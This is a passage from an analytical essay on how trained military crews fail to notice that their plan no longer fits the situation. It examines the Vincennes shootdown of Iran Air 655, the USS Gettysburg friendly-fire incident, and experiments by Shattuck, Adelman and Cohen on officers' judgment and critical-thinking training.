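Petrov also handled his evidence differently from the crew member investigators suspected of scenario fulfillment. He accepted that the system was reporting five missiles and asked what could have caused the report, whereas the crew member apparently distorted the data itself. Petrov's reasoning holds up well under the rule Nickerson described. If one real first strike in a hundred began with only five missiles, and half of all false warnings showed so few, then seeing five missiles instead of hundreds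 would divide the odds of a real attack by fifty. A programmer could have added that check in a line or two of code, but Petrov thought of it while the alarm was sounding.

Petrov's reasoning would have been just as good if five missiles really had been on their way. He would have been confident and wrong, and people would now cite him as an example of silent failure. He is famous because he turned out to be right, which makes him a poor guide to how duty officers usually behave. Nobody tested a hundred officers with the same alarm, and many might have followed doctrine and reported an attack.

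## The Vincennes shootdown: what the sensors showed and what the crew believed

The computers aboard the Vincennes recorded the second-by-second position of every aircraft they tracked and the buttons that most of the operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare what the crew's consoles showed with what the crew remembered seeing, which is rarely possible after a military mistake. Rear Admiral William Fogarty made this comparison within a month, and the US Department of Defense approved his report in August 1988. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, attached comments, and they disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered.

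The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by the radar return. The crew had to work out an aircraft's type and size from other signs.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. A year earlier, Iraqi forces had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. Standing instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". From 6:43 Greenwich time on the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

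### From takeoff to the firing key

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 6:47, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people aboard. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles.

An aircraft's transponder is a radio that answers a coded query with its own code, which helps a crew tell friendly aircraft from unknown ones. It can reply in several modes, of which Mode II is used only by military aircraft and Mode III by both airliners and military aircraft. Flight 655 replied in Mode III from takeoff until the missiles hit it, and the ship's main computers never linked any other reply to it.

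At 6:50 the ship's identification supervisor nonetheless announced a Mode II reply and a possible F-14. The ship's intelligence linked the code in the reply, 1100, to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor's separate readout accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He had set that distance by selecting the airliner as it left the runway, and it did not update as the airliner moved. For almost ninety seconds he was querying Bandar Abbas while believing he was querying the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. It would normally have been too far away for the ship to receive its reply, but that day a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far, an effect called ducting.

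The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the officers informed about aircraft nearby, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so this neither contradicted nor confirmed the F-14 report. Another operator then labeled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fought the ship. Those screens showed position, course and speed, but to see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to look at a small readout on a console.

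The crew looked for an innocent explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a navy history of the incident, reports that an officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner was late.

At 6:51 the ship told the admiral in command that it intended to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but wanted the crew to warn the aircraft first. In the same minute, an officer who had watched the aircraft slowly climb jumped up and told the captain, William Rogers, and the officer who advised him on air threats that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

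The crew's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 6:49, 7,000 feet at 6:51 and 10,000 feet at 6:52. So some of the crew were reading out its rising altitude over the radio while others were preparing to shoot.

Meanwhile the forward gun had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The recorded button presses suggest how much strain the crew was under. One operator asked the system for a missile-guidance radar more than twenty times, because the officer who had to authorize it had not completed the sequence.

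Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was giving off none of the radar signals that would have helped to identify it as a fighter. Then he heard that it was descending and speeding up toward his ship. He turned the firing key at 6:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet, killing everyone aboard.

The table compares some of the recorded data with what crew members reported at the time or recalled afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

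| Time | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles; Mode III only | A Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 6:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing | "Possible COMAIR"; another man recalled 8,000 feet and descending |
| 6:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | One operator recalled the altitude starting to fall between 25 and 20 miles |
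| 6:53 | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, climbing | An air controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 miles |
| 6:54 | About 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The crew remained confident in its account after the emergency ended. At 7:19 the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours after the shot, its written report still gave an altitude of 7,800 feet and descending, a speed of 445 knots and a Mode II reply, although headquarters had already heard that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. The error also reached the public through Crowe's first account, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft that was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside the normal air corridor. The aircraft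 was actually climbing inside the corridor, about three miles from the center line of an airway twenty miles wide.

### The psychological opinion

When the recordings and the testimony disagreed, Fogarty asked for a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He also wrote that the tactical information coordinator "appears" to have distorted the data to fit the scenario of an attacking fighter, and that his reports "could have influenced" the decision to fire. Later writers, including Arkin, have used the case with more confidence than Fogarty's wording supports.

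The diagnosis rests on Crist's inference that the coordinator could not have been relying on his readout, because it would have shown the aircraft climbing while he reported that it was descending. The medical experts suggested that a man who was sure he was watching an F-14 might reject data that did not fit. That is possible, but investigators can't observe an unconscious distortion. They can only rule out other reasons he might have reported a wrong number, and there were several.

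Fogarty's opinion also describes how the error spread. The coordinator thought the officer running the ship's air defense was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead, and was reportedly shouting toward the end. The adviser on air threats passed the coordinator's reports to Rogers without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown at once that the aircraft was climbing. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", people he had worked with and found reliable. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

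### A captain who relied on the system alone

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied only on its data for tactical information. Fogarty was describing a captain with better information, not an autonomous weapon, though people who argue for such weapons may want to quote him.

A machine deciding in the captain's place would have needed rules for a silent, climbing aircraft from Bandar Abbas. The standing instructions already labelled the aircraft an assumed enemy, and it was flying toward the ship without answering. Software that fired on any assumed enemy that came within ten miles without replying would have shot down the airliner even if it had tracked the climb perfectly. It might have held fire if it also treated a steady climb inside an airway as a sign of an airliner. The engineers would have had to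 think of that sign beforehand, but it is not an obscure one. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

The equipment was also partly at fault. The identification supervisor made his mistake because the readout was still picking up signals from the airport after the airliner had left, and nothing on it made this obvious. Fogarty recommended that the navy find a way to make the readout follow the selected aircraft, and that it reconsider whether to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room, thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

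### Why the crew thought the aircraft was descending

Fogarty thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had confused range with altitude. He might have called out only the range, and his listeners might have taken it for the altitude, or he might have misread the console and swapped the two numbers. If he called "eleven, ten, nine" as the aircraft approached, someone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet would think it was diving.

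The coordinator's testimony fits this explanation fairly well. He remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate he would get by reading the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet. The swap alone could have produced the false report, though expectation may also have played a part, since a man who expected an airliner might have noticed that a dive made no sense. The swap does not explain why several people remembered a speed of about 450 knots.

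Cox gave an explanation for the speed. Aegis assigns each aircraft a track number so operators can refer to it. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the Vincennes over a radio link, called it 4131, and the system kept that number and dropped the old one. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending toward its carrier. In Cox's account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet.

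Fogarty's timeline contains evidence for this. At 6:52 one of the ship's operators selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The altitude fits less well. The jet was at 11,900 feet, and its track number disappeared from the system forty seconds later, so the jet would have had to descend about 100 feet per second to reach 7,800 feet in that time.

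Fogarty also said there had been no crossover of track numbers. He based this on finding that two aircraft had never carried the number 4131 at the same time. But someone could still have asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474. The investigators could not recover the data from Rogers's console, so they could not see what he had looked up.

The altitude of 7,800 feet may have another source, the airliner's fall after it was hit. Fogarty matched one controller's memory of the figure to the altitude recorded 33 seconds after the first missile struck, and another crew member recalled hearing it after the shot. Several of the men who later placed the figure before the shot may therefore have been remembering the altitude of the falling airliner, or one another's accounts. Fogarty's list of the circuits on the ship's tape recorder does not include the internal one that carried the coordinator's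 reports, so the wording and timing of those reports depend on testimony from the same men.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions, argues that the crew interpreted poor information reasonably and that it is wrong to blame a bias. His argument works well for Rogers, who was directing a battle against the boats and whose advisers told him that an F-14 was diving at his ship, but less well for the adviser who had better information within reach and did not look at it.

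Some of the evidence Rogers relied on was also weaker than it seemed. He listed the aircraft's silence as one of his reasons for thinking it hostile. But the navy had warned in its briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. By the rule Nickerson described, silence there should hardly have changed the odds that the aircraft was hostile, because it was about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter. Silence on the international frequency was slightly stronger evidence, though Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to listen to it.

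The confusion was partly a result of Rogers's own decisions. According to Cox, Rogers pursued the speedboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after his helicopter reported that it was under fire. Some other navy officers, including captains of nearby ships, thought his aggressiveness had got him into the situation.

The track number and the confusion of range with altitude deserve more weight than scenario fulfillment as sources of the false report, because there is some evidence of each in the data or the testimony. Scenario fulfillment more plausibly explains why nobody checked the report.

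### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of these errors had been decisive. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report he argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He also thought a correct altitude would probably not have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. In his view, Rogers had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the boats until it was disproved, and "the proof never came".

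Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. He thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

The timing gives Crowe some support. Three minutes before the shot, the ship announced that it intended to fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, and its radio warnings were still giving a rising altitude. The coordinator testified that he had reported the descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. But the recorded data put the aircraft at 12 miles at the start of 6:54 and at 10 miles nineteen seconds later, so it passed 11 miles at about the moment Rogers turned the key, or just after. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to affect the decision. However, others remembered earlier reports, and Crowe accepted that the first had come 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Rogers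 had also held his fire at 20 miles, which suggests that he had not yet made up his mind.

Crowe's argument about the label is harder to accept. Rogers asked for permission to shoot at an F-14, and the admiral gave it on that basis. If the aircraft had been labeled unknown, one of them might have asked more questions, even with so little time.

If Crowe was right, a crew that read every display correctly would still have fired, and the fault would lie mainly in the rules, the geography and the decision to fight so close to an airport. That would make the Vincennes a poorer example of silent failure than people usually assume. Replacing the crew with a machine that never misread a display would not have saved the passengers unless someone had also changed the rules.

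### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner with a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, had heard the Vincennes identify the plane as an F-14. His crew pointed a missile-guidance radar at it, which might have made a fighter react, but the plane flew on. Carlson noted its altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

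Accounts differ on what Carlson thought the aircraft was. Fogarty recorded four reasons why he judged it harmless: it would not pass close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had done no harm. All four are consistent with believing it was an F-14. Cox wrote that Carlson took it for an airliner. The US Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes him realizing, as the wreckage came down, that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. It is therefore safer to say that he judged the aircraft harmless than that he identified it as an airliner.

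Some of his sailors did identify it. One read its transponder code and altitude and concluded it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for a regular Iranian airliner. He and a shipmate recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told. Another man described people growing excited and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

None of this reached Rogers. Cox explained that Carlson assumed the Vincennes had a better picture than he did because of its Aegis radar. The radar did give a better picture, but its crew was not using it. About three minutes before the shot, the officer commanding the surface ships had also placed the Sides under Rogers's tactical control, which made Carlson his subordinate. Carlson's judgment was sounder than Rogers's, but he did not share it.

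The crew of the Sides showed that people could read the available signs correctly, but they did so in easier conditions than the crew of the Vincennes. Their ship was not exchanging fire with speedboats or heeling over in a hard turn. The aircraft was passing the Sides, not heading straight for it, and no false Mode II reply had appeared on the ship's displays. If Carlson and Rogers had changed places, each might have made the decision the other did.

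### Where the failure lies, and what one case can prove

On 3 July the crew misread events and defended the ship against an attack that was not happening. Of the four steps that the captain at the bridge had to take, the crew as a whole failed at the second, recognizing from the signs that their reading was wrong. The first step, noticing a sign, was not their main difficulty. The aircraft's climb appeared on their consoles and in their own radio warnings, and one officer said aloud that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew acted quickly and kept headquarters informed, but on the false belief that they were under attack. Aboard the Sides, the failure came at the fourth step, telling others.

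Much of Rogers's own trouble came at the first step. His large screen could not show altitude, he had it set to follow the boats, and nobody told him in the last minute that the aircraft was still climbing. He did hear someone suggest "possible COMAIR", but without giving a reason.

The remedy depends on which explanation of the reported descent is right. If Rogers asked about an old track number, engineers should stop the system from reusing numbers so soon. If someone mistook range for altitude, a clearer readout or standard wording for spoken reports would help. If the coordinator's expectations changed what he saw, the ship needed someone whose job was to argue that the aircraft was an airliner.

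The Vincennes had a radar that was working exceptionally well and a qualified crew, apart from the inexperienced officer in charge of its air defense. The crew still came to sincerely believe something that their own displays contradicted. This one case is enough to show that trained people with good sensors don't always notice such a contradiction.

The Vincennes case can't show how often trained crews fail to notice that a plan no longer fits. Fogarty reported that American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Only two of those challenges went to commercial aircraft, while 125 went to Iranian military ones. He also reported that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center alone in one week that July. Nearly all airliners, then, flew past American warships safely. But a crew that never suspects an airliner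 of being hostile has no mistake to correct, so those flights reveal little about how well crews correct mistakes.

To judge how often crews fail to correct this kind of mistake, we would need to know how many times a crew first took an airliner for a fighter. If the Vincennes was the only failure in a hundred such cases, it was a rare lapse, but if there were only two cases, crews failed half the time. Corrected mistakes seldom lead to an investigation, and Fogarty's report contains no count of them.

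### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

The navy had more than thirty years to learn from the Vincennes before the crew of a similar ship made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the crew had mistaken it for an incoming missile. They also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Nobody died in either incident. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the aviators in the second jet felt it shake as the missile passed, then watched the missile fall into the sea.

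As in 1988, the crew was expecting an attack, and this time a real one had begun. The carrier's strike group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had first struck the Houthis in Yemen hours before. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. It was therefore reasonable for the crew to guess at first that an object flying toward the ships was a missile.

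In investigation findings released in December 2025 and quoted by Janes, the US Navy blamed too little joint training with the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means objecting to a decision firmly enough to stop it. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" in 1988 did not press the point.

Investigators found that Aegis had worked well on the Vincennes, but Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) listed failed equipment among the causes in the Gettysburg case, along with a long pattern of rushed training and a rapid series of missteps. Commanders saw the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the navy's code word for suspected friendly fire. Where equipment has failed, part of the problem may be that good information never reached the crew, so the Gettysburg is weaker evidence than the Vincennes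 that people disregard accurate data.

More aircraft have been lost to mistaken identity in 2026.

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counted four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire during the war with Iran. The latest was an F-16 that crashed near Iran on 4 December after its pilot ejected. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) attributed the friendly-fire account to US Central Command. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the military, two days after the crash, blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. That phrase could mean that the other aircraft's crew never received a sign that the F-16 was friendly, that they received one and misread it, or that the targeting equipment was faulty. Fogarty's team needed weeks of work with the Vincennes's recordings to begin to separate such possibilities.

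## Experiments on army and navy officers: how often they act on intent or revise a first impression

Accident investigators start from a failure and rarely learn how many other crews avoided one. Experimenters can give many officers a situation in which the plan no longer fits and count the good responses. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, did this for mission command in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). He tested whether company commanders would do what their battalion commander wanted once his order no longer fit the situation.

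### Sixteen company commanders, two surprises each

Four active-duty battalions took part: two tank battalions, a mechanized infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders thought they were practicing how to write orders.

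Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases the intent statement contained enough information to guide them. Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond, then read their answers and judged whether they matched his expectations. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

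The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 percent. Shattuck thought this was generous and made a stricter count. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and chose the expected action by coincidence. In three others, the chosen action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34 percent.

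Shattuck was right to drop the three coincidences, since an officer who misreads a report and happens to do the right thing can't be relied on to do it again. The case for dropping the other three is weaker. Mission command leaves the means to the subordinate, so a company commander who serves the purpose in an unexpected way may have done exactly what the doctrine asks. Dropping only the coincidences leaves 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Shattuck also made no correction in the other direction, although some of the 15 rejected responses may have come from officers who understood the intent but preferred another way to serve it.

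Thirty-two episodes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they had been independent, the rough 95 percent interval would run from 36 to 69 percent for the generous count and from 20 to 52 percent for the strict one. These intervals are too narrow because the episodes are clustered. Each company commander supplied two episodes, and each battalion commander issued the order behind all eight episodes in the battalion and then judged them, so a muddled order would have spoiled eight results together. If results within a battalion had a correlation of just 0.1, the 32 episodes would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval for the generous count would widen to roughly 32 to 73 percent. Even a rate at the top of this range is hard to reconcile with the idea that company commanders almost always do what their superior would have wanted.

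### Failing to notice, or noticing and choosing differently

Shattuck tested whether officers could interpret a surprise and choose a response. The situation reports told the company commanders that their mission had become impossible or was already complete, so these percentages don't measure how often officers notice a misfit. In the field, they would first have had to discover the change themselves, which can only lower the rate, although they might also have had a working radio and a chance to ask what to do.

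He gave a mixture of reasons for the mismatches. The unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the battalion commander's intent. Some had information about enemy units in front of them but did not work it into their picture of the battle, which is a failure to read the signs. Some kept rigidly to procedure in a plainly new situation. When something large and unexpected happened on a neighboring part of the battlefield, they would not leave their assigned mission even though the event endangered the larger aim. This is almost the same as the case of the company at the bypassed bridge, and again the result alone does not show whether an officer misread the situation or felt bound by his orders.

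Other mismatches did not come from a failure to notice. A few officers disliked the uncertainty and decided to wait for more information. They knew they were uncertain, so this wasn't a silent failure. Another officer recognized that he had to do something new and moved his company, but he didn't have enough time, and the enemy would have hit the company in the flank on the way. In some cases a battalion commander and a company commander meant different things by a doctrinal term such as "delay". Shattuck did not count how many mismatches each cause produced, so we can't calculate a rate of silent failure from his 53 percent.

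The people who wrote the orders were partly to blame. Shattuck reproduced an intent statement by a brigade commander who was proud of how clear his statements were. Most of it told each unit what to do and where, so it gave little guidance if those tasks became impossible. When a subordinate later asked what mattered most, the commander told him, with some irritation, to get one particular task right because otherwise another unit could not get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably the better statement of intent. A machine given the long written statement would have the same lack of guidance as a captain.

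Shattuck saw no link between the company commanders' success and how long they had worked for their battalion commanders, which ranged from one week to 21 months, though with 16 officers he could have missed a modest one. The successful officers first established where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to the procedures in the order, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting.

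The officers did all this in garrison, with time to think and no enemy fire, so stress can't explain the result. The study also included no episode in which the original plan still fit, so it could not show whether any officers abandon plans too easily, and there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 53 percent.

### Whether the order of the reports changes the judgment

Shattuck's company commanders received the surprising information in a single report, but an air-defense crew gets its information in pieces, and the early pieces may affect how the crew interprets the later ones. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when people give too much weight to early information and a recency effect when they give too much weight to late information.

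In simple cases, the order in which reports arrive should make no difference. The captain at the bridge should reach the same odds whether she learns of the quiet road or the engines first. If two captains receive the same independent reports in different orders and end up believing different things, at least one of them has made a mistake.

*Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1992) describes an experiment in which Patriot officers identified aircraft and took engagement actions in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. In some conditions, but not all, the order in which officers received the same information changed both how they identified an aircraft and what engagement action they took.

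In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman later offered an explanation for both primacy and recency: experienced operators try to fit each new piece of information into the account they already have. If they can explain the latest piece away, they keep their early impression; otherwise, they rely mainly on the latest piece and give the earlier ones too little weight. Adelman found the same pattern in two-person teams as in individuals.

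Part of this may be reasonable, because reports about an aircraft are not independent of one another. An aircraft that flies along an airway and then leaves it is behaving differently from one that starts outside the airway and then joins it, even though the two produce the same set of observations. An operator who treats them differently could be using the order as evidence. That is reasonable only when the order reflects what the aircraft did, rather than which radio message happened to get through first.

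Intelligence analysts have a related problem over longer periods. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave army analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would probably take. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design in detail. The analysts worked in pairs, chose among three routes and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items and gave a new estimate after each round. In every round, three items supported one of the two likeliest routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the pairs rated all 45 items by how far each supported or contradicted the route they favored.

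Because the items were balanced, a pair that initially favored either of the likely routes had little reason to become more certain. Yet confidence was generally high and tended to rise regardless of which route a pair first favored. Since pairs favoring different routes had seen the same evidence, greater confidence could not have been justified for all of them.

The item ratings suggest how this happened. The analysts usually recognized contrary evidence as contrary, but they gave it less weight than supporting evidence. They often rated it as neutral and sometimes took it for deliberate deception. Small discounts like this add up, even if a pair overlooks no report and makes no gross error with any single one. Suppose each supporting item should double the odds on the favored route and each contrary item should halve them, so that nine of each cancel out. A pair that starts at even odds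 but divides by only 1.5 for each contrary item ends the three rounds at about 13 to 1.

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether the result held in another complex task. They gave 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, 60 items of evidence on an unsolved case, the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three candidate causes were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had produced a spark, and that a sailor had planted a device. The first 30 items favored the ramming and sabotage theories and contained nothing against any of the three. Evidence against the theories came later, and by the researchers' ratings, friction ended with the best ratio of supporting to contradicting evidence.

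Participants again gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their current beliefs, but those beliefs did not affect whether they saw an item as supporting or contradicting a theory. This is a milder fault than the scenario fulfillment that investigators suspected on the Vincennes, because the participants recognized contrary evidence even though they gave it too little weight.

Discounting contrary evidence is not always an error. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, pointed out that no explanation fits every report on a battlefield, so even the true one will have reports against it. If twenty reports agree and one does not, the odd one is often unreliable, and an officer who explains it away may be right. In one of their examples, the enemy is expected to advance by a southern road and then bombs a bridge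 on that road. He may have changed his plan, but he may also have better bridging equipment than anyone thought, want to stop his opponent's reinforcements, or have made a mistake. This reasoning does not justify what the analysts did in the 1989 experiment, because they had as many contrary reports as supporting ones, and a pair of analysts who favored the other route would have dismissed the opposite set.

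### Teaching officers to question their own assessments

If officers hold on to first impressions because they haven't been taught to revise them, training might help, and people who object that machines are brittle could then compare them with officers who have had it. The US Navy paid for research on this after the attack on the Stark and the shootdown by the Vincennes. As part of that program, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, 1998) designed a course for officers who must judge the intent of an approaching aircraft.

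The central exercise is the "crystal ball". An officer states a conclusion, such as that two Iranian fighters circling in broad daylight do not mean to attack. The instructor says that, according to an infallible crystal ball, the conclusion is wrong, and asks how that could be. The officer might answer that the fighters plan to fire from a distance. The instructor says this explanation is wrong too and asks for another. The fighters may be a diversion, or may be waiting for other aircraft. After several rounds the officer has a list of the assumptions behind the original conclusion and can check some of them. The course also teaches officers to think further only if there is time, a mistake would be serious and the situation is unfamiliar.

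The course drew on interviews with naval officers, who described real encounters of this kind. In one, an aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering the ship's electronic queries. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed. The officer in charge of air defense tried to work out why a hostile aircraft would fly so slowly. If it was searching for the ship by eye, it would not be flying in a straight line. If it already knew where the ship was, it would be flying directly at it, and if it was searching by radar, the ship would detect the signals. The only explanation left was that it planned to fire blind, which he thought unlikely. He held fire and pointed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft as a warning, and it immediately switched on its transponder and identified itself as friendly.

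Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. At the navy's school for surface warfare officers in Newport, 40 officers took 90 minutes of training while 20 others spent the time on unrelated activities. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, 35 officers from several services had two longer training sessions, with no comparison group. At both schools, the officers watched simulated encounters that paused three times for questions.

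| Measure | Newport: untrained and trained officers | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence listed per pause | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for such evidence per pause | 0.4 and 0.7, not statistically reliable | 2.6 and 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.3 and 3.6, not statistically reliable | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, one scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81%, reliable at the first pause only |
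| Agreement with an expert, the other scenario | No change | No change |

The most consistent gain is in the amount of conflicting evidence officers listed, but they were asked to list evidence against a given assessment. An officer who can do this on request may still not think to do it while an aircraft is approaching the ship. The officers also worked alone and could not maneuver, fire or call for information during the scenarios. At Monterey, where there was no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from using the simulator a second time.

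The accuracy results are encouraging but patchy. In each experiment, the officers' assessments moved toward those of the retired naval officer who wrote the scenarios, but only in one of the two scenarios. At Newport, that scenario involved aircraft that were either on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Like the expert, trained officers were less inclined to call the aircraft hostile and somewhat more inclined to offer help with the rescue. A course that merely made officers more reluctant to see an attack would have produced the same gain. Accuracy did not fall in the other scenario, which is somewhat reassuring, and at both schools the officers' confidence in their preferred assessment held steady or rose slightly.

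The crystal ball could also be misused. An officer practiced at explaining how an aircraft might be hostile despite the evidence could talk himself into firing. Cohen and colleagues anticipated this and taught officers to doubt an explanation that needs several untested and unusual assumptions. The cruiser officer's reasoning shows that step working. It is unclear whether an average officer would take it with a minute left.

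### The army version, and the opposite mistake

The army experiment of 1996 produced weaker results. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues analyzed the answers of 37 officers, 29 of whom took a 90-minute course at Fort Lewis. The other eight were a comparison group at Fort Riley. The officers read about the invasion of an imaginary island called Arisle and judged a series of assessments, first using initial information and then again after receiving more.

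Training did not reliably increase the number or quality of officers' arguments. Trained officers made fewer irrelevant remarks, 25 percent of their statements against 39 percent in the comparison group. They did not produce a reliably larger share of arguments against the assessment in front of them, although the course aimed to increase that share. The researchers measured accuracy as closeness to a retired lieutenant general's ratings, and trained officers were significantly more accurate on two of the eight problems. If training had no effect and the problems were independent, two or more such results would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The general's ratings are also an imperfect standard, since he and the other expert, a major in the reserves, differed by more than a point on average on a five-point scale.

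One of the two successes was a problem that asked whether the people of Arisle would support an American landing. The first part described a popular elected governor. The second added that a nationalist party was drawing large crowds with the slogan "Arisle First!", and that nobody had resisted the invaders. Before anyone analyzed the answers, the general had picked this problem as the most likely to show a benefit from questioning assumptions, and he was right. The trained officers averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.6 for the others, and were much less confident. In both groups the accuracy and confidence scores add up to exactly 5, which implies that the general's own answer was "don't know", so the gain in accuracy and the loss of confidence are the same result. The training brought officers closer to admitting that the evidence did not settle the question. This is a valuable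 change for anyone worried about silent failure, but it comes from a single problem and eighteen officers.

Contrary to the usual picture, officers in the same experiment did not always cling to their first idea. On three problems, officers who had at first agreed with the assessment took mixed new information as evidence against it, while those who had disagreed did not change their minds. Cohen and colleagues called this a "disconfirmation bias", a readiness to drop a view too soon. On another problem, the untrained officers read the new information as support for whatever they already thought. The researchers suggested that training had corrected whichever mistake officers tended to make on a problem, although only one of these effects was statistically significant. If officers do make both mistakes, advice to "be more willing to abandon the plan" would help some of them and make others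 worse.

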